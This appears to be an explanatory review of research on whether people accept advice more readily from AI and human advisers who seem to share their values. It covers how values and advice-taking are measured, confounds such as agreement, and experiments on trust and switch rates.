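# Perceived value similarity and acceptance of AI advice on contested questions

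## What are perceived value similarity and advice acceptance, and how are they measured?

Perceived value similarity is how closely a person believes an adviser's values match their own. Advice acceptance is how far that person's judgement or choice moves towards the adviser's recommendation. Researchers study the two together because people now bring contested questions to AI chatbots. Informed people disagree on these questions because they weigh values differently, not only because they lack facts.

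*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) introduces its study of AI advisers with a parent who has to choose between a promotion and time with the children. Suppose the parent asks a chatbot what to do, it recommends keeping the family time, and the parent turns the promotion down. The parent may have recognized that the advice was well argued, trusted the chatbot because it seemed to put family first, or already decided before asking. Someone who sees only the advice and the decision cannot tell which of these happened.

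About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Far fewer use them for personal advice, and the number depends a lot on how pollsters word the question. In the same survey, only 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). But when YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) polled US citizens in April about "advice on a personal matter", 25% had used AI for it at some point, while 50% had not and would not consider it.

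The most detailed breakdown is in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. It found that 27% of adult internet users use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a group that includes people who only use a chatbot for amusement. Within that group, 39% (about one in ten adult internet users) had used AI to think about their career or education, and 31% to deal with major family issues. Usage logs also show people asking AI for career advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance, meaning that the user asked what they themselves should do. Of those requests, 26% were about careers.

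Fewer people ask chatbots about politics. In October 2026, 8% of US adults were using them for information about that year's elections, according to a Pew survey of 5,273 people reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). Most of these users wanted to know about candidates or issues. A May poll by caucusai, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), had found 15% planning to seek political information from chatbots, but it covered only registered voters and asked about intentions. In the YouGov poll, 73% said that AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 8% said that they should. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the day before the midterms that chatbots make such recommendations anyway.

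All these figures count people who ask, not people who change their minds, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers need ways to measure both values and changes of mind.

### From values to a profile

Most people would say that they value both success and kindness, but they differ in which they put first when the two conflict. This difference is central to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, whereas an opinion on rent control concerns a single policy. Almost any action serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's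 example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the demands of social interaction and the survival of groups, and arranged them in a circle. In order, the first five are power (status, and control over people and resources), achievement (success by social standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and challenge) and self-direction (independent thought and action). The other five are universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with regularly), tradition (respect for inherited customs), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others) and security (safety and stability), which is next to power. Adjacent values have related motives, so a person can usually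 pursue both at once, while values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict.

The circle has two axes. One sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (tradition, conformity and security). The other sets self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) against self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. People everywhere feel both tensions, according to *Understanding values*, a short i2Insights guide to the theory. The promotion dilemma lies mainly on the second axis, between benevolence towards the children and achievement.

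Schwartz's original survey had respondents rate 56 abstract values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. It was long, and people with little education struggled with it. The Portrait Values Questionnaire replaces the abstract words with short descriptions of people who hold particular values. Park and colleagues gave their participants the 21-item version, in which respondents rate on a six-point scale how similar each person is to themselves. Every value has two portraits except universalism, which has three. The researcher averages the ratings for each value and then usually subtracts the respondent's average across all 21 items, because some people find nearly everybody similar to themselves. This gives a value profile of ten scores, each relative to the respondent's own average.

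Suppose the parent averages 5.5 on the benevolence portraits, 4.0 on the achievement portraits and 4.3 overall. Subtracting the overall average gives profile scores of +1.2 for benevolence and −0.3 for achievement, and a researcher would conclude that the parent's values favour keeping the family time.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues infer the favoured option from whichever of the two competing values scores higher, even when the gap is small. For about a third of their 121 participants, the gap averaged less than 1.04 points on the six-point scale. A profile also doesn't predict what someone will do. A parent who puts their children above everything may still take the promotion to pay for the children's education. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the profiles only to construct their advisers, not to predict participants' answers.

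### Three meanings of "shares my values"

A researcher can give the same questionnaire to a chatbot and compare its ten scores with the parent's. This is measured value similarity, and it doesn't depend on what the parent thinks of the chatbot. Researchers usually summarize it as a single number, such as the correlation between the two profiles. That number could be high even if the chatbot and the parent differ on the two values that matter to the decision about the promotion, as long as they match closely on the eight that don't.

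Perceived value similarity is a belief, so the researcher has to ask about it, for instance by having the parent rate their agreement with a statement such as "this adviser shares my values". The parent has never seen the chatbot's profile and is guessing from its tone, a few remarks and its recommendation. A chatbot that opens with a warm sentence about family could get a high rating with almost any profile.

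The advice itself can also reflect the user's values in two ways, and one can occur without the other. Decision alignment means the adviser recommends the option favoured by the user's measured values. Reason alignment means the adviser argues from values the user ranks higher, whichever option it recommends. A chatbot that tells the family-minded parent to take the promotion because the extra money will help care for the children has reason alignment without decision alignment. A chatbot that tells the parent to decline because they will then be free to take a bigger offer later has decision alignment without reason alignment.

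Studies often switch between these meanings, which can invalidate their conclusions. Suppose an experimenter matches a chatbot to participants' questionnaire scores and finds no effect on acceptance. Shared values may not matter, or nobody may have noticed the match. The experimenter can't tell which without asking participants how similar the chatbot's values seemed to their own.

### Measuring whether advice moved anyone

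The standard tool for measuring acceptance is the judge-adviser experiment. The participant, called the judge, gives a first answer, sees or hears the advice, and then gives a final answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) ran a very simple version in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and marked which held more, on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". A recorded voice then gave a virtual adviser's opinion, and participants marked the scale again, with their earlier mark still visible. The same three steps work for any question, provided the researcher collects the first answer before the advice arrives.

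When the answers are numbers, the usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the parent rates the case for taking the promotion at 40 out of 100, the chatbot rates it at 80, and the parent's final rating is 50. The parent has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two initial ratings, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A score of 0 means that the advice had no effect on the rating, and 1 means that the person adopted the advised rating. Scores can fall outside that range. A parent who reacts against the chatbot and drops to 30 scores −0.25.

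The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the chatbot had said 42 and the parent had drifted to 44, the weight of advice would be 2, even though the four-point movement could be noise. If the chatbot had said exactly 40, the parent's first answer, the score would be undefined because the denominator would be zero. Averages are also ambiguous, since a mean of 0.3 could describe a group in which everyone moves a little or one in which three in ten people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work suggesting that the second description is often more accurate, because judges tend either to keep their opinion or to switch to the advised value.

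Many contested questions have a yes-or-no answer. For these, researchers use the switch rate, which is the share of cases of initial disagreement in which the person changes to the advised answer. If 80 parents disagree with the chatbot at first and 20 of them switch to its answer, the switch rate is 25%. The measure is easy to understand but coarse, because a parent who becomes less certain but doesn't switch counts the same as one whose view doesn't change at all. Both measures also need a comparison group that answers twice without advice, because some people change their answers when asked again.

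On either measure, people usually move toward advice less than they should to be accurate, favouring their own opinion even when the advice is good. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. In the research that Sergeeva and colleagues review, people discount advice less when they see the adviser as more expert, and less when it comes from an algorithm than from another individual. In some of those older studies, advice shifted numerical estimates by almost 50% when people considered it perfect, by about 30% when it was average and by about 10% when it was bad.

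Discounting advice on a factual estimate is a mistake, because two equally well-informed people who split the difference will on average get closer to the truth than either would alone. It is much less clear that the parent is wrong to give the chatbot's view a weight of 0.25. The parent knows the children and the job, and will live with the result. People have no obligation to move halfway toward an adviser's view on a question about what matters most in their own lives.

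### What makes advice sound when no answer is right

If accepting advice is not automatically good, the quality of the advice also matters, and that is hard to judge on contested questions. An experimenter can check an estimate of dots by counting them, but there is no answer key for the promotion. Anthropic classified nearly 38,000 guidance conversations and still listed what makes AI guidance good among its open questions.

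A narrower standard does not require a known correct answer. Under it, advice is sound, regardless of who gives it, if its facts are true, its reasons support its conclusion, it considers the relevant objections, and it stays the same when the user rewords the question. In the promotion example, the chatbot should not invent details about the working hours. If it recommends the job for the children's sake, it must explain how the job would benefit them, through money or otherwise, and it should address the fact that they will see less of their parent. It should also give the same recommendation whether the parent asks "should I turn this down?" or "should I take it?".

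Two chatbots could pass all of these tests and recommend opposite things. This should be possible, because if only one side's advice could pass, calling advice sound would just mean that it matched that side's values. The standard is still useful because much advice would fail it.

Advice can also be convincing without being correct or well reasoned. In an experiment from the early ChatGPT period, Sergeeva and colleagues had 300 Americans rate ten health statements from −10 (surely false) to 10 (surely true), then gave them an AI verdict and let them revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, some also saw an irrelevant or vague explanation, and some saw a plausible explanation that ChatGPT had written to support whichever verdict the experimenters chose. When the verdict came without an explanation, it was wrong half the time, yet more than half of the participants moved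 towards it. The kind of explanation made some difference, but often less than whether participants received a suggestion at all. A later UK AI Security Institute study, which Anthropic cites, also found that people were very likely to adopt AI guidance, whether the stakes were low or high.

Raters' own values may affect their judgments of soundness. For example, a rater who would never put work before family may find the argument for the promotion weak because of its conclusion. One way to check for this is to compare raters who share the values in the advice with raters who do not. Park and colleagues used this check on an easier task, in which annotators identified what each reply recommended and which value it appealed to. They required the two groups' performance to differ by no more than 5%. A study of soundness would need a test at least as strict.

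### Why agreement spoils the evidence

If a parent has already decided on family time when a chatbot recommends it, the advice changes nothing, but careless researchers will still count it as accepted. This is the agreement confound, and it is worst when the adviser shares the person's values, because such an adviser will more often recommend what the person was going to do anyway.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Before any advice, 70 of 100 parents lean towards family time and 30 towards a promotion. One chatbot recommends family time, and afterwards 73 choose it. Another recommends the promotion to a similar group of 100, and afterwards 39 choose that. The first chatbot scores higher on the share of people who chose what it recommended, by 73% to 39%. But only 3 of the 30 people who initially disagreed with it switched (10%), compared with 9 of 70 for the second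 (about 13%), so the second has the higher switch rate.

Counting only disagreements removes most of the problem, but some bias remains. When an adviser with very similar values disagrees with someone, the question is likely to be a close call for both of them. An adviser with opposed values will also disagree on matters where the person has firm convictions. People change their answers more easily on close calls, so the like-minded adviser can have a higher switch rate even if nobody cares about its values. Experimenters can avoid this bias by setting the advice independently of the adviser's identity, for instance at a fixed distance from each person's first answer.

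Agreement also affects how far people trust the adviser next time. Pescetelli and Yeung started from the observation that people who never learn the right answer can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them, especially when they feel sure of themselves. This works fairly well if the two make their errors independently. A person who is right 70% of the time and an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1), which comes to 66% of questions. An adviser who shares every one of the person's biases is right only 70% of the time but agrees on every question, so anyone going by agreement alone will prefer the worse adviser. In the experiments, trust became distorted in predictable ways when participants got no feedback, which is never available on contested questions, and the advisers' errors were correlated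 with their own.

### A design that could separate the causes

To find out whether people accept advice because the adviser seems like-minded or because the advice is sound, an experimenter has to vary the adviser's similarity and the advice's soundness independently. In the resulting two-by-two design, a similar or dissimilar adviser gives sound or unsound advice. Each participant states a first judgement, is randomly assigned to one of the four combinations, receives the advice, and then judges again. The advice differs from the first judgement by the same amount in every combination.

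The numbers below are invented weights of advice, to show what different explanations would predict.

| If this is true | Similar, sound | Similar, unsound | Dissimilar, sound | Dissimilar, unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only similarity matters | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Only soundness matters | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Each adds something | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Similarity replaces scrutiny | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

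The bottom row is the most worrying because people in it tell good advice from bad when the adviser's values seem different from their own, but stop checking when the values seem similar. A study that used only sound advice would miss this, since both advisers would score 0.4 and similarity would seem harmless.

Existing experiments cover parts of the design. Sergeeva and colleagues varied whether the verdict was true and how good the explanation was, and recorded participants' judgements before and after the advice. However, they used factual questions and did not vary the adviser's values. Park and colleagues varied the advisers' values but not the soundness of the advice. Their participants chose among advisers, so there was no initial judgement against which to measure a change.

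An adviser that seems to share the participant's values is the hardest part of the experiment to build. It has to disagree with the participant so that the experimenter can measure whether the participant moves toward its advice, but disagreeing may itself suggest that it doesn't share their values. The experimenter would have to establish the similarity beforehand, for example through the adviser's answers to unrelated questions, and then ask participants after the advice whether they still saw the adviser as similar.

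## Why do people trust human advisers who share their values?

Few people can check a nuclear plant's safety calculations or tell whether a regulator has set the right limit for a pesticide, so they have to rely on experts whose competence they can't judge. The psychologists Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist proposed, in what is called salient value similarity theory, that people in this position ask an easier question, whether the expert cares about the same things they do in the matter at hand.

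Salient value similarity is narrower than a match between two of Schwartz's value profiles. Cvetkovich and Winter (2007), in *Trust in Cooperative Risk Management*, define salient values as a person's idea of what a particular problem is and which goals and means should guide the response to it. According to the theory, a hiker will trust a forester about a forest if they agree that it exists mainly to shelter its rare animals, even if their profiles are quite different. A parent considering a promotion may stop trusting a careers adviser with a matching profile if the adviser treats the promotion as a question about salary when the parent sees it as one about the children.

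Cvetkovich and Winter describe trust based on shared values as a quick, largely emotional reaction to someone who seems to be "one of us". People can also rely on strangers for other reasons, such as a good track record. Airline passengers rely on safety regulations and crew training without asking what the pilot values. Trust based on shared values matters more when such assurances are missing.

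Trust based on shared values can survive some bad behaviour. In Cvetkovich and Winter's discussions with Californians about endangered species, some people thought the US Forest Service shared their wish to protect the animals but often failed to act on it. Those who blamed tight budgets or political pressure tended to trust the agency anyway. Those who thought it should have resisted the pressure tended to distrust it, though less than people who thought it had the wrong goals altogether.

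### From shared values to perceived risk

The theory became influential because it offered an explanation for why people disagree about dangerous technologies. Shared values produce trust in the people and institutions in charge. Trust then makes the technology seem more beneficial and less risky, and these perceptions determine whether people accept it.

Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed University of Zurich students about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. They tested the chain from value similarity through trust as far as perceived risks and benefits, and their model fitted the answers well for all three topics.

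They also checked a less obvious prediction. People who consider a technology risky usually consider it less useful too, although plenty of things are both dangerous and useful. If trust is behind both opinions, the link between them should weaken among people who trust the authorities equally. Suppose that trust correlates at −0.5 with perceived risk and at 0.5 with perceived benefit, and that risk and benefit correlate at −0.4. (These numbers are invented.) The correlation with trust held constant is then

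(−0.4 − (−0.5 × 0.5)) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.2

which is half the original figure. In the Zurich data, the link between risk and benefit did weaken when the researchers controlled for trust.

The idea that people rely on trust because they lack knowledge has held up less well. In another study from 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards and found that trust in the authorities was correlated with perceived risk and benefit only where students felt they knew little. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, repeated that study with 1,070 people and 33 hazards. People who trusted the authorities again saw less risk, but the link was slightly stronger among those who felt they knew more (−0.18, against −0.15 among those who felt they knew less). In an exploratory analysis, the link was also stronger among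 people who felt they had little personal control over the hazard. People may therefore rely on trust because they depend on someone else, however much they think they know. The replication did not test whether perceived shared values lead to trust, because it measured confidence in the authorities and not whether people thought the authorities shared their values.

### The same correlations read backwards

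Someone who dislikes genetically modified food may hear a regulator call it safe, reject the conclusion, and then decide that the regulator can't be trusted and must care more about industry than about people like them. In this case, the person's opinion of the food shapes their view of the regulator's values and trustworthiness. Researchers call this rival explanation the associationist model, and Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) tested it on genetically modified food. Rousselière and Rousselière (2009), in *On the Impact of Trust on Consumer Willingness to Purchase GM Food*, describe it and the causal model as the two main approaches to the subject.

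The Zurich survey results are compatible with both explanations. If a general like or dislike of nuclear power drives all the answers, students' stated trust partly reflects that attitude. Holding trust constant would then remove some of the attitude's influence and weaken the link between risk and benefit, as the causal model also predicts. A good statistical fit shows that the proposed causal directions are compatible with the correlations, but the reverse directions may fit equally well. Surveying the same people twice would help establish which opinion changed first, though an older attitude could still explain both. In his 2021 review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist wrote that most studies of trust used surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and called for more experiments.

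Cvetkovich and Winter report studies of how people responded to news about the managers of nuclear plants and food production. Good news raised trust more among people who already trusted the managers, and bad news lowered it more among people who already distrusted them. People's existing opinion of an adviser can therefore affect how they respond to new evidence about that adviser.

Shared values do not go with greater trust everywhere. Beilmann and Lilleoja (2015), in *Social Trust and Value Similarity*, compared the values of 51,308 people in 29 European countries with the prevailing values in each person's country. People whose values were typical of their country tended to trust others more in countries where trust was generally high, but less in countries where it was low. The study measured similarity to a whole population and trust in people generally, so it provides little evidence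 about trust in experts.

### Experiments that set the adviser's views first

Experimenters can avoid the problem of direction by choosing what views the adviser expresses and then measuring trust. Meijnders, Midden and colleagues (2009), in *The role of similarity cues in the development of trust in sources*, did this with a journalist writing about genetically modified food. In their first experiment, with 261 people, readers trusted him more when his attitude matched theirs, though they may have just been rewarding a conclusion they liked. In the second, with 172 people, readers also trusted him more on genetically modified food after he had expressed an attitude they shared on an unrelated subject, which approval of his conclusion about the food can't explain.

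Trusting an adviser more is different from moving towards the advice, and Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, measured both. They asked 152 London students whether they agreed with five statements, such as "money matters more than most things". The students then estimated the yearly risk of death from activities like scuba diving, mining and taking heroin, with help from two advisers. One adviser had supposedly given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had given the opposite answers. One adviser was also more accurate, with typical errors of about 5% of the true figure, compared with 20% for the other. The students saw the true figures for the first 16 activities, so they could learn which adviser was more accurate, but they had only the advice for the next 16.

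In that second half, students put more weight on the more accurate adviser and, separately, on the one who shared their values. The effects added together without interacting, so there was no sign that students excused a like-minded adviser's mistakes. Neither effect made students' estimates lean heavily toward one adviser. Average reliance on the more accurate adviser was about 0.6, where 0.5 means equal reliance on both.

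This is good evidence that an adviser's apparent values can change how people use advice, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Whether an adviser thinks that "being sociable is a good thing" has no bearing on how many people die canoeing. Either people treat almost any shared value as salient, or the theory is too narrow. The "dissimilar" adviser may also have seemed unpleasant. A student who wanted people to be more moral and do more for the environment met an adviser who rejected both, and many people would be wary of such an adviser whatever their own values. Twyman and colleagues acknowledge that trust may depend partly on how close an adviser comes to an ideal, such as honesty.

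### Shared politics and coloured shapes

In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) chose a task nobody could have a prior opinion about. Their American participants sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". In the first experiment, the researchers labelled the shapes at random, so there was no rule to discover, and participants were right about half the time.

During the learning stage, shapes and political statements appeared in an unpredictable order. One statement, for example, claimed that a lower voting age would get young people interested in politics. After answering each item, participants saw the answer of one of four sources. They believed the sources were people who had done the task earlier, but all four were algorithms. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source was right on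 80% of the shapes and the other on 50%, no better than chance. After every shape, participants saw whether they and the source had been right.

All four sources agreed with the participant on roughly half the shapes. Pescetelli and Yeung had shown that people come to trust an adviser who agrees with them on the task itself, but here no source had that advantage over the others.

Participants then answered 12 questions about which of two sources was more similar to them, and only the 97 of the original 154 who got at least 11 right continued. In the choice stage, they judged 120 new shapes, this time without learning the correct answers. For each shape, they gave a first answer, chose which of two sources to hear from, saw that source's answer and then answered again. They expected a bonus that depended on their performance, so they had a reason to choose the source that was better at judging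 shapes.

The table shows the results of this experiment and a nearly identical second one with 101 people. Choosing at random would put each source at 25% in the second column.

| Source | Share of consultations | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, 80% accurate | 33%, then 33% | 75, then 72 | 62%, then 58% |
| Similar politics, 50% accurate | 30%, then 27% | 69, then 67 | 57%, then 45% |
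| Opposed politics, 80% accurate | 24%, then 23% | 63, then 62 | 58%, then 52% |
| Opposed politics, 50% accurate | 13%, then 18% | 56, then 58 | 42%, then 41% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted a politically like-minded source that was only guessing more often than they consulted an accurate source with opposing politics. The gap was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. In both experiments, participants rated the like-minded source as more competent, even though they had seen the other source get far more shapes right.

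Because of this preference, participants gained little from seeing how accurate each source was. If the sources stayed as accurate as they had been earlier, the answers participants asked for in the first experiment would have been right about 67% of the time. Choosing sources by coin toss would have given 65%, and always choosing the more accurate source on offer would have given 75%.

Accuracy mattered more once participants had seen a source's answer. The accurate source with opposing politics changed their minds at least as often as the like-minded source that guessed, although accuracy and politics both had an effect overall. The more striking result is therefore whom people chose to ask. The rates at which people changed their answers exclude anyone who did not consult all four sources. In the first experiment, this removed 27 of the 97 participants, quite possibly those with the strongest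 political preferences.

The first experiment also gives a hint that people may rely on similarity instead of scrutinizing advice, which would be worrying. Accuracy made a clear difference to the switch rate for sources with opposed politics (58% against 42%) but not for like-minded ones (62% against 57%). In the second experiment, accuracy mattered about equally for both. These results are too weak to conclude that people stop checking advisers who resemble them.

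Marks and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect of political similarity was due to the inflated competence ratings. This method estimates the total effect, then estimates what remains when the ratings are held constant, and attributes the difference to the ratings. The ratings accounted for about 40% of the effect on whom participants consulted and practically all of the effect on switching. The researchers also tested the reverse path, in which accurate sources come to seem more similar and people choose them for that reason, and found no support for it.

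Unlike the Zurich survey, the experiment can show that politics caused the difference in how participants treated the sources, because the researchers assigned each source's politics independently of its accuracy. Whether a shape is a blap also has no political meaning, so participants can't have started by liking an answer and then assumed that its source shared their views.

The competence explanation is less secure because the study did not manipulate the competence ratings. Participants might have rated a source highly and followed it simply because they liked it. The study also had no politically neutral source, so it cannot show whether participants were drawn to like-minded sources or avoiding the others. Agreement on political statements is only an indirect measure of shared values.

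If this explanation is right, it differs from salient value similarity theory, which says that shared values reassure people about an expert's motives. A stranger sorting shapes has no motive to mislead anyone. Shared politics seems instead to have made the source look more skilled, through what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect spreads to others. If shared values only reassured the parent about a careers adviser's motives, the parent would still question the adviser's salary figures, whereas a halo effect would make the parent more likely to believe them.

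### Experts and peers on what ought to be done

Questions about blaps have correct answers, and participants got to see them. On a contested question, people can't check an expert's answers this way, and it is less clear how much the expert's competence matters. Meyers, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, cite the idea that people accept experts' authority on how to do things more readily than on which things to do. For example, people might accept an economist's advice on how to trade efficiently with another country, but not on whether to trade with it.

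Meyers and colleagues tested whether experts change such beliefs more than ordinary people do. They had 204 Americans rate two statements on a five-point scale: that trade with China makes most Americans better off, and that returning to the gold standard would improve prices and employment. Participants then saw how 100 people had supposedly answered and rated the statements again. The researchers attributed those answers to professional economists in half the design and to the general public in the other half, but kept the answers the same.

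Participants moved towards the consensus whether it came from economists or the public. On trade, the average rating shifted by 0.17 points when the consensus came from economists and by 0.11 when it came from the public. On the gold standard, the shifts were 0.31 and 0.13. Neither difference was statistically reliable, which matched an earlier result by Johnston and Ballard (2016). But the economists' consensus produced the larger shift on both issues, and a larger sample might have shown a modest advantage. Just over half of the participants said they trusted economists on economic policy, but this trust did not predict how far they moved.

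Overconfidence seems to be part of the reason. In later experiments, Meyers and colleagues asked people to explain step by step how something worked, which tends to show people how little they know. Afterwards, economists did influence their views more than the public did, even when what they explained was unrelated to the economic question.

Meyers and colleagues call these beliefs normative, meaning they concern what ought to be done, but both statements are predictions about economic effects. A question like the parent's depends far more on values, and expertise might matter even less there. The experiments also don't show that peers persuade because they seem like-minded. The 100 people had mixed political preferences, and the experiments mainly compared economists with the public, not people with similar values with people with different ones.

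### Two guesses about machines

All of these participants believed they were hearing from people. In the 1990s the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues argued that this might not matter much, because people apply social rules such as politeness to computers even when they know that computers have no feelings. This is known as the media equation. If it holds for advice, a chatbot that seems to put family first should gain the parent's trust much as a human adviser would, and the parent might also overestimate how good it is with salary figures.

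According to the rival unique-agent hypothesis, people see machines as a different kind of agent and expect different things from them. The parent might assume that a chatbot is impartial and good at arithmetic but has no values of its own. A warm remark about family would then do little to increase the parent's trust, because the parent would not think the chatbot had any values to share.

The sources in the blap experiments were actually algorithms, so an experimenter could repeat the task with the same programmed answers and tell half the participants that the sources are machines. The media equation predicts that like-minded sources would keep their advantage under either label. If people instead hold machines to different standards, the advantage should change with the label.

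## Do people follow an AI more when it shares their values?

People say they prefer advice from an AI that shares their values. Whether they actually follow that AI more depends on how researchers measure it. In an experiment on allocating kidneys, people who disagreed with an AI were more likely to switch to its answer if its values resembled theirs. But the AI with different values changed more decisions overall, because it disagreed with people more often and so had more chances to change their minds.

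### Robots, hostages and gunmen

The first experiments predate ChatGPT. In *The effect of value similarity on trust in the automation systems* (2021), Yokoi and Nakayachi studied whether people trust a machine more when it shares their utilitarian or deontological approach to ethics, according to Li and Xu's *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction* (2025). A utilitarian judges actions by their consequences, and would probably want a self-driving car to hit one person if that saved five. A deontologist thinks some acts are wrong even when they save lives. The study was about trust in transport and medical systems, and someone can trust a system more without changing any decisions because of it.

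As late as 2025, Li and Xu knew of no other published study on the subject, but a closely related one came out the same year as Yokoi and Nakayachi's. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) asked 89 people aged 22 to 32, recruited through university mailing lists, to imagine rescuing a hostage from a building with the help of AI agents. The participants first filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and the researchers used each person's ranking of its ten values to build five agents. One agent promoted the person's top two values, another the next two, and so on down to the bottom two.

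Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear. The rest of the message depended on the agent's values. For example, an agent that promoted self-direction and security let the participant choose the equipment but told them to hand the kidnapper over to the police. After each message, participants rated how similar the agent's values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

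The manipulation failed because participants, on average, rated the agent built from their third and fourth values as more similar to them than the agent built from their top two. The researchers therefore ignored which values each agent was built from and compared participants' similarity ratings with their trust ratings. Participants tended to trust an agent more when they rated it as more similar to them, with a correlation of 0.46. When asked which agent they would take into the building, more than 72% chose the one they had ranked highest on similarity and trust.

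This result has the same weakness as the Zurich survey on nuclear power and pesticides. A participant who liked an agent's message may have rated the agent highly on everything, including its values. The agents also recommended somewhat different things, so some participants may have just picked the plan they thought was best. Of the 55 participants who explained their choice, 42% mentioned common values and 23% said the agent's advice was balanced.

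The failed manipulation is more informative than the correlation. Among participants who felt closer to the agent with their third and fourth values, Mehrotra and colleagues found that the top values were most often self-direction, universalism and achievement, while the preferred agent most often promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. The researchers suspect that the second set of values matters more when someone is about to enter a building with an armed kidnapper inside, as salient value similarity theory would predict. Participants may also have seen different values in the messages from the ones the researchers intended. Either way, building an AI from someone's questionnaire doesn't guarantee that they will see it as like-minded.

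*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) estimated what people cared about from their choices rather than from questionnaires. In two experiments with 54 people in total, participants searched a simulated town for gunmen. Before each building, they saw the chance that a gunman was inside, and a recommender advised them whether to send for an armoured robot. Waiting for the robot took about 15 seconds. Participants who met a gunman without it lost 5 health points.

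If a building has a 20% chance of containing a gunman, entering it unprotected reduces health by one point on average. Whether saving 15 seconds is worth that loss depends on how much someone cares about health compared with speed. This preference is much narrower than a value in Schwartz's sense, but the recommender can learn it by watching the participant. Some versions of the recommender kept their own weighting of health and time, while another learned the participant's weighting and adopted it.

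In the first experiment, the system started learning from a good estimate of what people typically wanted, and adopting the participant's own weighting brought no clear benefit. In the second, it started without such an estimate, and adopting the participant's weighting increased trust, agreement with the recommendations and intention to rely on them. It didn't improve the team's objective performance. A typical weighting may already be close enough for most people, although the first experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), a follow-up to this work, describes simulations in which the match mattered for trust when overall risk was high.

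The extra agreement doesn't show that the recommender changed anyone's mind, because participants chose only after seeing the recommendation. A recommender that shares their weighting also gives better advice by their own standards. Someone who hates wasting time is right to prefer a recommender that takes this into account, even if they don't care whether it is "like them".

### Fewer disagreements, more switches

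Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, studied the ethical question of who should get a donated kidney, and looked separately at the cases in which people and the AI disagreed. Doctors can estimate how long each patient would live with the kidney, but no medical fact settles whether this should count for more than, say, the years a patient has already waited.

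The researchers randomly assigned participants to make the decisions without an AI, with recommendations from an AI whose ethical values were similar to theirs, or with recommendations from an AI whose values were dissimilar. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on decisions. But when a participant and the AI disagreed, the participant was more likely to change their decision if the AI's values were similar to theirs.

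These two results sound contradictory, but the arithmetic is simple:

changed decisions = disagreements × switch rate

In a hypothetical set of 100 decisions, a similar AI disagrees with someone 15 times, and the person switches to its answer in 40% of those cases, which makes 6 changed decisions. A dissimilar AI disagrees 50 times, and the person switches in 20% of those cases, which makes 10. The similar AI is twice as persuasive in each disagreement but changes fewer decisions. To change as many, it would need to persuade the person in 10 of its 15 disagreements, or 67%.

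The switch rate is the better guide to whether people defer to like-minded advisers. A hospital that wants to know how far an AI would alter who gets a kidney should look instead at the total number of changes and their direction. The 10 decisions in the example all move towards values the person doesn't hold. If a hospital gave all its staff the same AI, many would probably find its values unlike their own, and it could change a lot of decisions even though each person rejected most of its objections. Narayanan and colleagues made a preliminary analysis of such shifts in ethical preferences across their participants.

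Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the switch rate was higher because the AI displayed similar ethical values through its recommendations, and not because participants perceived the AI as similar and trusted it for that reason, which would be the obvious explanation. The effect therefore depended on something closer to measured than to perceived value similarity.

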